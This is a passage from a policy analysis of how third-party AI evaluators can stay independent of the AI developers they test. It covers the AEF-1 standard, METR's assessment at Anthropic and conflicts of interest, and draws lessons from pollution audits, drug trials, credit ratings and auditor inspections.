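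The results depend heavily on how the researchers chose the articles. They drew 25 from a pool they had collected for its focus on capture. The other 75 were Reuters stories about AI regulation from the months around three international AI summits. Lobbying appeared in 40 per cent of the first group and 3 per cent of the second.

Applying the list also took a lot of judgement. Two people labelled each article separately, and at first they chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles, some of the same mechanisms for 44 and none of the same for 35. They settled the differences by discussion and dropped labels they could not agree on. Some of the mechanisms, such as hyping a technology or ignoring copyright law, may be objectionable without being capture in Carpenter and Moss's sense. Birhane and colleagues say that their results cannot link any mechanism to a regulatory outcome, which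 is somewhat at odds with their call to treat capture as an emergency.

Interviews can identify routes of influence that would never appear in a public record and show what informed people worry about, but they can't show how often those routes are used or whether they work. News coverage can document particular events, such as an official's move to a company, but it favours conflict and famous names, so it is unlikely to mention a clause that lets a developer delay an evaluator's report. Both studies are mainly about government policy. They make it plausible that AI firms would try to influence their evaluators, and give some idea of how, but they contain no case in which a firm's role in designing an evaluator changed a test result.

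### A levy, assigned evaluators and a right of access

Stigler thought it pointless to lecture railway regulators about serving the public. To change their behaviour, he argued, one had to change their political support and "reward commissioners on a basis unrelated to their services to the carriers". Critics of shared design want something similar for AI evaluators.

In a full version of their remedy, the law would require developers to pay a levy into a common fund, perhaps in proportion to their revenue. A public body would hold the money, choose an evaluator for each model from a list of qualified ones, and pay a fixed rate. The law would also require the developer to provide the model, the relevant documents and access to staff. An evaluator that found a serious fault would not risk losing its fee or its next invitation, because the developer would control neither.

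In *Outsider Oversight* (2022), Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues compared AI audits with audits in finance, health and environmental protection. They concluded that audits were unlikely to hold companies to account unless the institutions around them were carefully designed. Wei and colleagues recommend independent funding for auditors, which one of their interviewees suggested.

Later proposals differ in how much influence they leave the firms. The industry-convened fund proposed in Tech Policy Press, for instance, would still give firms a say in writing the rules, the stage at which Stigler's argument gives most reason to worry. A trial with environmental auditors in India offers some support for pooling payments and assigning auditors, although it changed other things as well.

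The levy and the assignment of evaluators address the worry about incentives, and the legal right of access makes evaluators less dependent on firms for access. None of the three does much about a shared outlook, since the evaluators would still come from the same small community. Firms would also have new things to lobby over, such as the rate of the levy, the list of qualified evaluators and who runs the fund.

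### Would a public system do better?

Industries can capture public bodies too. Stigler's examples were all public bodies, so his work is a weak reason to prefer a government agency to a private evaluator. Political leaders can also redirect a body such as the US institute for reasons unrelated to safety.

Moss and Carpenter offer the best reply. They argue that capture varies a great deal between agencies, that people often allege it on thin evidence, and that known safeguards can limit it. In 1927, for example, the US radio regulator refused to open more of the spectrum to broadcasting, which later writers treated as a classic favour to existing stations. A chapter in their book finds essentially no evidence for that, because listeners and manufacturers had supported the decision too. Another finds that US mine-safety regulators become more aggressive after well-publicised disasters, whatever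 the industry would prefer. The safeguards include public comment on draft rules, court review, press scrutiny and officials whose job is to argue the opposite case.

This reply also weakens the claim that shared design *ends* in capture, because if industry influence doesn't always capture a public agency, it presumably doesn't always capture a private evaluator either. US nuclear utilities, for example, set up strict inspections of themselves. Critics can still say that public bodies usually have more of the safeguards. A citizens' group may be able to comment on an agency's draft rule and challenge the final version in court, but it generally can't do either with a confidential contract between a developer and its evaluator. This seems to be the strongest form of the case against shared design, and it depends on whether the public body really has those safeguards.

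The other main objection is that keeping firms out deprives evaluation bodies of expertise. Tai (2019), in *Harnessing Industry Influence*, argues that industries produce useful information while trying to influence regulators, and that they bear the expense because they benefit from the influence. An agency that shuts out the influence will follow the public's wishes more closely but may know less.

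Critics can answer part of this easily. Under their remedy, a developer would still hand over documents, answer questions and object on the record to a test it thought misguided, but it would no longer decide whether the objection succeeded. However, a right of access covers only existing information. It can't make a developer run an experiment it would rather not run, or volunteer an explanation nobody knew to ask for. A law could require some tests, and the fund could pay outsiders to carry out others, though both would be slower and more expensive than having a willing developer run the tests.

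The long-term answer is for evaluators to have their own expertise. Moss and Carpenter report that US public health agencies gained some independence from industry partly by building their own scientific staff, while the bureau that oversees gun dealers remained much less independent. They also discuss work by the political scientist Nolan McCarty, who recommends that regulators be able to train and build careers outside the regulated industry.

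Dividing oversight among several bodies can make collusion harder, but in a very technical field each body may know less and rely more on the firms. A levy spread over a dozen small AI evaluators could create that problem, while a levy that funded two or three large ones would give developers fewer people to win over.

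## The case for private evaluators bound by independence rules

Evaluators often need an AI firm's help to test its models well. In August 2026 the non-profit Transluce published an evaluation of how AI models respond to people in a mental health crisis, using more than 50,000 simulated conversations with 77 versions of models from several developers. Newer models handled obvious crises much better than older ones but still sometimes struggled in less clear cases, such as roleplay about suicide. OpenAI and Anthropic supplied anonymised information about how people talk to ChatGPT and Claude, which made the simulated users more realistic. Those two firms and Google DeepMind also gave Transluce special access so it could study how the models evaluators usually test differ from the apps most people use. If Transluce had refused all dealings with the firms, its evaluation would probably have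 been worse.

People who take the middle position accept this kind of contact and try to limit what firms can do with it. Their rules cover who may own an evaluator, how a firm may pay it, who has the final say over its report and what it must disclose. Unlike a compulsory levy, such rules don't need a new law. Outsiders can also check many of them without judging anyone's character. For instance, they can find out whether a developer owns part of an evaluator, even though it is very hard to tell whether the evaluator would resist pressure from the developer.

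### The AI Evaluator Forum

The most developed set of rules comes from the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of outside evaluators that is separate from the Frontier Model Forum, which belongs to the AI firms. Transluce founded and chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, according to Transluce's *Governance*. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) lists eight founding members, none of which is an AI developer: Transluce, METR, SecureBio, Meridian Labs, the research organisation RAND, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, the Collective Intelligence Project and Princeton University's Holistic Agent Leaderboard.

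The Evaluator Forum published its standard, AEF-1, on 4 December 2025. Kalkar and colleagues cite it with Conrad Stosz, Transluce's head of governance, as first author, and METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) records that METR staff also contributed. The European AI Office, which oversees general-purpose AI for the EU, has endorsed key provisions of the standard.

Evaluators wrote the rules for evaluators, which keeps the tested firms at a distance. But the evaluators who wrote them still had an interest in a standard that their own organisations could meet. A rule against hiring former AI company staff, for example, would have been awkward for several of them.

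### What AEF-1 requires

AEF-1 applies to one evaluation at a time, and its checklist lets an evaluator show whether that evaluation met the minimum conditions. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, the researcher Joe Bak-Coleman (2026) quotes several of the main clauses to argue against them.

Section 2.2 requires that the firm providing the system "did not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator". A developer's subsidiary would clearly fail, but that sentence doesn't settle whether an evaluator that has no parent company but gets most of its income from one developer would fail too.

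AEF-1 doesn't rule out payment. SecureBio, which tests whether models could help people cause biological harm, helped write the standard and asks some firms to cover the cost of its assessments. To meet the standard's conflict-of-interest rules, it discloses whether it received funding and refuses any money that depends on the results. A fee for a finished report still gives an evaluator some reason to please the client, but much less than a bonus for a favourable report would.

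Section 2.3 requires evaluators to publish a conflict of interest policy and put it into practice. Section 2.4 requires them to disclose potential conflicts relevant to the evaluation, including a competitor's equity stake in them and whether any evaluation staff "simultaneously" work for the firm under test or its direct competitors.

These are mostly duties to disclose, so members' own policies matter a lot. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy*, written to satisfy section 2.3, goes beyond disclosure by barring anyone from evaluating a developer's systems while working for that developer or holding a significant financial interest in it, including through a spouse or dependant. Transluce itself holds no equity in AI developers.

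Adan and colleagues summarise the minimum access an evaluator needs as the freedom to put open-ended queries to a model, and the ideal as access to its internal workings. The evaluator also needs enough time and computing power to try something, look at the result and try again. SecureBio asks for versions of a model without safety filters, to find out what the model could do if someone got round them. If SecureBio's access was too limited to assess something properly, it says so in its public report.

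Finally, the evaluator must keep control of the scope, the methods and the presentation of results. Under SecureBio's version of this rule, developers see a report before publication and can point out confidential business information, but they can't remove a result because it makes the model look bad. If SecureBio redacts something, it tells readers whether the missing material affects the conclusions.

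### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's work at Anthropic in the autumn of 2026 gives an idea of how a completed checklist relates to what happened. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Some details below come from a news summary, Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), and the checklist answer on employment comes from Bak-Coleman.

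| Subject of the AEF-1 rule | What happened at Anthropic |
|---|---|
| Control | METR is a non-profit that relies on donations |
| Payment | METR took none, but Anthropic gave it free use of AI models for the work |
| Employment | METR answered "No" to the question about simultaneous employment; one evaluator was in talks with Anthropic about a job |
| Access and time | METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data |
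| Publication | METR could share its main conclusions; Anthropic could redact any non-public information |

METR's "No" was accurate, since talking about a job isn't the same as having one. METR also described the talks in the disclosures section of its report, where Bak-Coleman learned of them. But someone who read only the answer to that question would have gotten the wrong impression.

The last row had larger consequences for the public. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice the earlier rate, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers. METR had secured the right to disclose that redactions had happened and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know roughly where evidence is missing,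 but they still have to trust METR about what it contained.

### The September 2026 letter

In September 2026 the leaders of several AI companies called for embedding outside evaluators in their firms. The AI Evaluator Forum responded on 18 September with an open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which sets five conditions. More than 100 people signed it, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and Joy Buolamwini, founder of the Algorithmic Justice League.

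1. AI companies should not own or govern the evaluator or have other significant commercial business with it, and no payment or reward may depend on its findings. The evaluator keeps full editorial control and discloses and reduces its conflicts of interest.
2. Each company should bring in several evaluation organisations with different expertise, and let them explain where they disagree with one another or with the company's staff.
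3. Evaluators should be open about their methods, findings, access and terms. Companies should narrow their confidentiality agreements and allow evaluators to speak directly to the board. They may ask for redactions only for a limited time, and only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety.
4. Companies must not retaliate against an evaluator for unflattering conclusions. This includes protection against lawsuits and funding that would continue after a bad report.
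5. Evaluators should have the same access as senior employees who do comparable risk work, including private conversations with staff, with exceptions for the data of customers and other outsiders.

The commercial condition would exclude some existing evaluators, apparently including Accenture, whose evaluation practice is a venture with Anthropic. The third condition also allows fewer redactions than METR's terms with Anthropic, under which the company could redact anything non-public. Anthropic's reason for those redactions might still fit the letter's exception for intellectual property, so a company could use that exception to withhold a lot.

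Some of the same ideas appear in the companies' own rules. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. It's odd for a firm to define independence for its own evaluators, but publishing the definition at least lets outsiders hold the firm to it. In the same announcement, Anthropic gives a METR team "employee-like access". A team that works inside a company and needs its systems every day can hardly avoid some operational dependence, even if it is financially independent.

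The letter is not binding. Its signatories want someone to standardise and enforce conditions like these, which might eventually mean accrediting evaluators. They describe embedded evaluation as one part of outside oversight that shouldn't replace the rest. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a member of the Evaluator Forum, warns in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* that a badly designed system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than it protects people.

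### Limits on revenue and equity

*Frontier AI Auditing*, from January 2026, puts more weight on auditors' financial ties. Its lead author, Miles Brundage, runs one of the Evaluator Forum's founding members. The paper would limit how much of an auditor's revenue can come from a single client. It would also bar lead auditors from holding equity in the companies they audit, since they could lose money by reporting a serious fault.

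The revenue limit is meant for evaluators that no firm owns but that couldn't survive losing one client. It is hard to apply in AI, and Brundage and colleagues admit that such limits are difficult to meet in a market with few clients. If an auditor worked only for the six companies that signed the White House accord, each would supply about 17 per cent of its revenue even if it earned the same from all of them, which is already above a 15 per cent limit. An auditor with two large clients and a few small ones would exceed the limit by much more.

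The auditor could find other work, perhaps testing systems for hospitals and banks, but that would pull its staff away from the most advanced models. A regulator could also start with a generous limit and tighten it as the market grows, but then the auditor would be most dependent on its clients while it was setting precedents for everyone else.

Several evaluators do not charge the companies they evaluate, which removes the fee as a reason to be lenient. Transluce had carried out no paid evaluations by November 2026, and METR took no payment for its work at Anthropic. Evaluators that do not charge need another source of funding.

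### Shared funders and staff

By late November 2026 the Evaluator Forum had twelve members. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) looks at who funds and staffs them and finds a repeated pattern in which wealthy people invest in AI companies and also give to charities, those charities set up or support evaluators, and staff move between all three. One METR board member had earlier advised Transluce, and the co-founder of another member organisation had worked for OpenAI and for a charitable funder.

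Bak-Coleman asks how people would react if the companies were BP and Shell and the charities had a similar name and purpose. The argument concerns whether evaluators appear independent, and it doesn't depend on anyone acting in bad faith. It applies METR's own conflict test to the evaluators. METR asks its staff to imagine publishing the full details of a conflict and consider whether a reasonable outsider would have "materially less trust" in the assessment.

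There is good evidence that at least some of the ties are large. Transluce reports that 38 per cent of its 2025 revenue came from the personal holdings of employees at two firms it tests, with 32 per cent from Anthropic employees and 6 per cent from OpenAI employees. All of this money was unrestricted donations, and none came from the companies themselves.

If the donors own shares in Anthropic, their employer, a report that badly damaged the company's value would also shrink the wealth behind their gifts. But a single critical report probably poses little threat to that wealth, and people who fund an evaluator presumably want it to find problems. Transluce also refuses money from anyone who wants editorial control or wants it to avoid a subject. Bak-Coleman's essay describes the ties but doesn't identify a finding that a funder changed.

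Curi reported complaints about some evaluators' closeness to effective altruism. That closeness might make them stricter with developers, because an evaluator worried about catastrophe has little reason to go easy on a dangerous model. But such an evaluator may spend its time on catastrophic risks and neglect everyday ones. Bak-Coleman regards predictions that AI will destroy humanity as crank claims, so part of the dispute is about which dangers deserve attention.

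The evaluators have three main replies. Some refuse fees from the companies, they publish policies and figures that critics can use against them, and few people outside the industry know enough to do the work. The 32 per cent figure strengthens the second reply, because it is public only through Transluce's own disclosure. Refusing fees leaves evaluators reliant on donors, and Tech Policy Press describes philanthropic support for assessments as unpredictable and insufficient.

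The small pool of experts also leads to some awkward arrangements. METR has helped AI companies develop their safety policies and has run pilot risk assessments with five of them, including Google DeepMind and Amazon. An organisation that advises a company on its policy and then assesses that company may be partly reviewing its own advice, even if the company doesn't pay it.

### Checking the gaps in AEF-1

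After the first essay, people involved in the Evaluator Forum's work contacted Bak-Coleman and pointed to AEF-1, which prompted a second essay five days later. In it, Bak-Coleman objects that the standard runs to about 19 pages and 39 references without engaging with the long literature on conflicts of interest, while the medical journal editors' policy takes about a page. That comparison is a little unfair, because much of AEF-1 covers access and methods, which a journal's disclosure policy doesn't have to address. The essay's objections to particular clauses are stronger than this one.

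The clearest gap is in the employment question, which covers only people who work for the firm or a direct competitor at the time of the evaluation. It leaves out someone who resigned a month earlier, a former consultant and someone with a job offer. By contrast, *PNAS*, a leading scientific journal, counts interests from the 48 months before an author submits a paper.

Section 2.4's general duty to disclose potential conflicts could still cover all of these. It seems to have worked for the job talks at Anthropic. It worked less well in a May 2026 METR risk report that assessed OpenAI among others. According to Bak-Coleman, one person credited in that report had recently left OpenAI, and the AEF-1 checklist didn't mention it. A specific question about the past four years would remove the need to guess what counts as a potential conflict.

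Bak-Coleman is also right about competitors, though this gap is narrower. Section 2.2 prohibits control by the firm under test but doesn't mention its rivals. A competitor's stake could give an evaluator a reason to be too harsh. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, became one of OpenAI's embedded assessors in November 2026, and Anthropic had invested in it in 2025. If Anthropic still has the stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but wouldn't disqualify Goodfire for it. There is no public evidence that Anthropic controls Goodfire.

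Two American heart associations treat ties to a competitor as relevant when they write medical guidelines. A panel member with such a tie may join the discussion but can't vote on the recommendations it affects. AI evaluators could copy this rule fairly easily. A former OpenAI employee could explain how the company's systems work and leave the conclusions to colleagues. The evaluator would lose much less expertise this way than by banning people with such ties.

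The rules rely heavily on the general duty to cover personal ties. Bak-Coleman imagines an evaluator who gives his shares in an AI company to his sister before testing its model, and argues that no specific question in the checklist would catch this. Transluce's recusal rule covers spouses and dependants, so it wouldn't automatically apply to a sister either. The employment question covers only the evaluation staff, so it would miss a spouse's seat on the board of a company's foundation. Adding questions about close relatives and partners would help, but no form can cover every friendship in a small field.

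The objection about donors is that they can hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. None of the clauses Bak-Coleman quotes covers donors' investments. Transluce's figures are unusually detailed, but they count a donor as a developer's employee only if the person worked there when making the gift. The 32 per cent would therefore leave out an outside investor or a founder who had left with a large shareholding.

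Better questions could easily close most of these gaps. The lure of future access is harder to address because it lies outside the evaluation that the checklist describes. An evaluator could meet every condition and still soften a report in the hope of seeing the company's next model. Adan and colleagues discuss research suggesting that people who depend on industry resources may avoid findings that could jeopardise their access, even if nobody tells them to. They also observe that AEF-1 assumes the evaluator already has enough access to be assessed.

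The September letter comes closer with its ban on retaliation, but the protections it spells out concern lawsuits and funding. A company that declined to renew an evaluator's invitation could say it wanted a fresh perspective, and this would sound reasonable because the letter's second condition encourages firms to use several evaluators. A fixed term of several years, agreed before the first test and covering future models, would reduce the pressure for most of that time. It would also require the company to give up some of its choice over who tests it, which none of the rules about equity, fees or employment does.

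## Does the firm that pays get a better verdict?

Rules about evaluators' fees and clients matter most if payment changes what evaluators report, and it may not. An evaluator has a reason to please the firm that pays it, but it also has a reputation to protect, and a client gains little from a report that nobody believes.

### When softening a report pays

Suppose an evaluator finds a serious fault in a client's model and considers calling it minor. A softer report makes the client more likely to renew the contract. But an accident, or another evaluator, might later reveal how serious the fault was. An evaluator that cared only about money would soften the report when

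(*s* − *h*) × *V* > *q* × *C*

where *s* and *h* are the chances of renewal after a softened and an honest report, *V* is the profit from the renewed contract, *q* is the chance of exposure and *C* is what exposure would cost the evaluator.

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a renewed contract would bring an evaluator $1 million in profit, and that softening its report raises the chance of renewal from 50 to 90 per cent. Softening is then worth $400,000. If exposure would cost an established evaluator $3 million in other business and has a 5 per cent chance of happening, the expected cost is $150,000, so the evaluator softens the report. A new evaluator with only $1 million to lose has even less reason not to soften its report.

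If a common fund pays a fixed fee and assigns evaluators to clients at random, the client can no longer reward leniency, so the gain from softening falls to zero. Re-testing changes the other side of the inequality by making exposure more likely. If someone independently repeats one evaluation in five, and a repeat always reveals a softened report, the chance of exposure rises from 5 to 24 per cent.

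| Arrangement (invented numbers) | Gain from softening | Expected cost, established evaluator | Expected cost, new evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client chooses and pays | $400,000 | $150,000 | $50,000 |
| Client chooses and pays, plus re-testing | $400,000 | $720,000 | $240,000 |
| Random assignment and fixed fee | $0 | $150,000 | $50,000 |
| Random assignment, fixed fee and re-testing | $0 | $720,000 | $240,000 |

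Re-testing alone keeps the established evaluator honest, but the new one still gains $160,000 by softening its verdict. Random assignment with a fixed fee keeps both honest. However, the model doesn't account for the possibility that a client could offer a bribe, or that an evaluator sure of its fee could skip most of the tests. Re-testing makes both riskier, which is a good reason to combine it with the other changes.

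The model also treats softening as a deliberate choice, so it doesn't cover evaluators who have sincerely come to share a client's outlook.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The strongest test of these changes comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, plants there with a high potential to pollute have had to file a yearly environmental audit, and each plant hires and pays its own auditor. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) describes a two-year test of a reform to this system, which Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran with the state's pollution regulator.

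The old system had formal safeguards. An audit firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports. But plants reported paying only about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, when a proper one at a typical textile plant cost around 40,000, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. About half continued as before. For the other 233, the researchers changed four things:

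1. They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
2. They paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
3. They sent staff from engineering colleges, unannounced, to repeat a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year they tied pay to accuracy. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

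Near the end, the researchers also repeated readings at a sample of plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. Auditors had reported that 93 per cent of these plants were within the legal limit for airborne particles, but in the repeat readings 59 per cent were over it. Almost three quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit, compared with 19 per cent of the repeat readings.

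Auditors also reported some very clean plants as only just compliant. This looks more like writing down a safe number without measuring anything than like careful flattery. The false reports may therefore have come partly from cheap audits and partly from a wish to please the client.

Under the reform, false reports of compliance fell by about 80 per cent. Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system had overstated the share of readings within the limit by 29 percentage points, and the reform cut that overstatement to about 5 points. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more violations at the plants where the reform applied. Differences in honesty between firms could not explain this, so it is strong evidence that the arrangement changed the firms' behaviour.

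About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at the reformed plants (a standard deviation measures how much readings typically vary). The estimate depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group. Capping the highest 0.5 per cent of readings lowers it to 0.14, although Duflo and colleagues give reasons to think those readings were genuine. The drop came mainly from water pollution at the worst plants, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. This makes sense because the regulator threatened to close a plant or cut off its power in more than 70 per cent of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 per cent where the plant was less than one and a half times over.

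Duflo and colleagues can't say which part of the reform caused the improvement, because every reformed plant got every part of it and the sample was too small to split further. Reported pollution at the reformed plants jumped at the start of the second year, when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped. But the researchers did not assign the bonus at random, so something else might have caused the jump.

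They also argue that each part works less well without the others. Re-testing is less effective if plants can still hire whoever is known to be lenient, and so is random assignment if the fee doesn't cover the cost of the work.

So the experiment is good evidence against letting a firm choose, pay and negotiate with an auditor whom nobody checks, but weaker evidence that payment by itself was the problem. The central pool also held money raised for the study, so the experiment didn't test a levy on the plants. It is also hard to know from a two-year trial whether the effect would last, since the re-testers might eventually collude with the auditors.

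### Drug trials and missing results

Medicine has much more data on who pays, but in most of it funding was not assigned at random. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review of 75 papers, compares manufacturer-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies that had other sponsors.

| Outcome | Industry-sponsored studies relative to others (95% confidence interval) | Papers |
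|---|---|---|
| Favourable results on whether the product works | 1.27 times as likely (1.17 to 1.37) | 25 |
| Favourable overall conclusions | 1.34 times as likely (1.19 to 1.51) | 29 |
| Favourable results on harms | 1.37 times as likely (0.64 to 2.93) | 4 |
| Conclusions that agree with the study's own results | 0.83 times as likely (0.70 to 0.98) | 6 |

If half of the independent studies favoured a product, the first figure would imply that about 64 per cent of the sponsored studies did too. The row on harms is the closest to AI safety testing, but it is also the least certain. Because it draws on only four papers, the true figure could plausibly lie anywhere from well below 1 to close to 3.

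The last row matters to anyone who reads only the summary of an evaluation. Sponsored studies were less likely to draw conclusions that matched their results, so a sponsor may influence the interpretation even when the data are sound. Cochrane found no general sign of sloppier methods in sponsored studies, which were better at blinding (keeping people in the study from knowing who received which treatment).

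One innocent explanation is that companies pay for trials of drugs they have good reason to think will work. *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) accounts for this by comparing trials of the same drugs under different funders. Wyeth, which made the antidepressant Effexor, was the sole funder of 14 trials comparing it with Prozac, and Effexor came out ahead in 12. It came out ahead in only one of the three trials with other funding. Across antidepressants and antipsychotics, a drug appeared 49 per cent more effective when its manufacturer sponsored the trial.

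Oostrom finds that most of this gap arises because trials were more likely to be published when the sponsor's drug did well. Adding the unpublished trials shrinks the gap considerably. Differences in the trials' length, dosage and patients did not explain it. So even if every published trial were honest, doctors would still get too favorable a picture. In the model's terms, nobody needed to soften a report, because the sponsor could withhold the disappointing ones.

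The effect was smaller after 2005, when leading medical journals began to require researchers to register trials before running them. Other norms changed around the same time, so registration may not explain the whole decrease. The finding still matters for AI. A developer could withhold reports even if evaluators were paid from a common fund, but a public list that recorded each evaluation before it began would at least show that some reports were missing.

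Even among industry-funded trials, the amount of control industry has seems to matter. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* covers 409 such trials with a clear result for or against the sponsor. The result favoured the sponsor in 92 per cent of trials funded only by industry and 80 per cent of those with mixed funding. This could again be because companies pay the whole cost of the trials they are surest about.

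Industry-funded studies don't always report better results. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* reviews research on cholesterol-lowering drugs before trials in people. It finds that studies without industry sponsors reported effects more than twice as large as sponsored studies did, though only three of the 49 studies were funded entirely by industry and another 12 partly. One possible reason for the difference is that a company deciding whether to pay for an expensive human trial wants accurate results, because an early study that overstated the drug's effect would cost it money. An AI developer may likewise want a candid private test while it can still fix the model, but a more favorable report once the model is about to go on sale.

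### What happened when borrowers began paying for ratings

Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. Standard & Poor's (S&P) used to charge the investors who read its ratings, but in 1974 it began charging the companies whose bonds it rated, as its competitor Moody's already did. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) uses Moody's ratings of the same bonds as a benchmark. S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's while investors paid, but rose to the same level once the bond issuers paid.

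As the model would also predict, S&P gave higher ratings only to bonds that promised larger fees or had weaker credit, where the issuer had the most to gain from a generous rating. Duflo and colleagues cite a later comparison by Strobl and Xia that found a similar pattern. The gap between an issuer-paid agency's ratings and an investor-paid agency's was wider when the issuer-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

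But the higher ratings may be more accurate if the old ones were too low. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) examines the switches at both Moody's and S&P and finds that issuer-paid agencies became relatively more accurate and timely at predicting default. The higher ratings that Jiang and colleagues found may therefore reflect better information. An issuer that pays for a rating might share more about its finances, for instance, much as an AI developer might give more access to an evaluator it has hired.

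The two findings are hard to reconcile, but defaults are the better test of a rating because they show what later happened to the bond. Higher ratings on riskier bonds would be worrying if those bonds then defaulted more often than their ratings implied. The equivalent for AI would be to compare evaluators' reports with later incidents, which is difficult while serious incidents are few and evaluators don't use a common scale.

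Rating agencies' good behaviour in the 1970s didn't guarantee good behaviour later. Kalkar and colleagues point to the years before the 2008 financial crisis, when a bank that failed to get a top rating for a package of mortgages from one agency could try another. The problem is as much that the bank chooses the agency as that it pays the agency, and it gets worse when the bank can see a likely rating before committing.

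Charging someone other than the rated company can also replace one bias with another. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) describes research in which raters paid by an investor leaned towards that investor's position in the company. An investor who has bet against a company presumably prefers a low rating. The bias was smaller when the company's other investors were sophisticated enough to scrutinise the rating. Donors to AI evaluators could have a similar influence.

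### Financial auditing after Enron

The United States tried a different remedy after accounting scandals brought down the energy company Enron, the telecoms company WorldCom and the audit firm Arthur Andersen. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 limited what auditors could sell to their clients besides audits and created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect auditors. Companies still hire and pay their auditors under the Act. Three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator, supported making companies change auditors regularly, but Congress did not adopt the idea.

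In the model, the ban on other services reduces *V*, because an auditor has less future income to lose by upsetting a client. Rating agencies kept their income from other services. Moody's earned $1.2 billion from such services in 2015, on top of $2.3 billion from ratings, according to Money and Banking's *Credit ratings and conflicts of interest*.

Inspection raises *q*. The PCAOB inspects the largest audit firms every year and smaller ones at least every three years, and the law requires it to publish reports on the results. Compulsory fees from listed companies and brokers fund the PCAOB, and the SEC oversees its budget, so the auditors cannot threaten to withhold its funding.

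The new oversight seems to have made investors trust company accounts more. They reacted more strongly to earnings news once it took effect, and because it reached different companies at different times, a general change in the markets is a less likely explanation. But this measures what investors believed, and an inspector could reassure them without improving the audits.

The inspections themselves show that plenty of audits still fell short. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) tracks how often inspectors found that one of the four largest firms had signed off on a company's accounts or financial controls without enough evidence. (The accounts could still have been correct.)

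| Inspection year | Share of inspected Big Four audits with a serious deficiency |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 26% |
| 2023 | 26% |
| 2024 | 20% |
| 2025 | 8% |

At Ernst & Young, the deficiency rate fell from 37 per cent in 2023 to 28 per cent in 2024 and 5 per cent in 2025. The 2025 fall was too large to be luck, so either the auditors improved remarkably or the inspectors became more lenient. The blog post suggests the inspectors became more lenient, because the SEC had replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget and staff. Audit firms can also privately challenge draft findings before the public sees them. Some may have done so, since the final reports came out months later than the year before, on dates spread over nine weeks.

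The post describes this as speculation about a confidential process. Deficiency rates had already been falling, and some of the improvement is probably real. But the case shows a weakness in relying on re-testing, since someone has to keep the inspectors honest too. A politically vulnerable inspector can make bad audits less likely to be caught without changing the rules for auditors.

### How much of this applies to AI?

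No experiment like the one in Gujarat appears to exist for AI evaluators. The closest thing is a computer simulation in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, in which language models played AI developers, funders and a regulator. In one version, the evaluator became a business, and developers could pay to submit a model up to ten times per round and publish only the best score. Paying also gave them early information about how new tests would be scored. In both runs of this version, the gap between models' scores and how well they served users widened slightly compared with runs without these changes. Two runs can suggest the direction of an effect but provide very little evidence about its size.

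The simulated evaluator never adjusted a score in a firm's favor, either. Firms got higher scores mainly through repeated attempts. If a score varies randomly around a model's true level, the best of ten tries will on average be about one and a half standard deviations too high. Meta did something similar before releasing Llama 4, when it privately tested 27 versions on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of AI models. This is more like the missing drug trials than corrupt auditing.

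An evaluator with few clients has more to lose from losing one, so *V* is probably large in AI. The effect on *C* is less clear. An evaluator known for leniency would lose business only if its clients wanted honest reports, or needed to convince someone who did. In Gujarat, leniency could attract customers. A small market can also help keep evaluators honest, because everyone knows them and a scandal would do lasting damage to their reputation. Duflo and colleagues accept that concentrated markets give auditors better incentives, but add that recent US experience suggests this isn't enough without a regulator.

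Random assignment would work less well if only two or three evaluators were qualified to assess a given risk, because a developer could stay on good terms with all of them. Evaluators also need time to learn how a company's systems work, and replacing them every year would waste much of that time. For cases like this, Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year.

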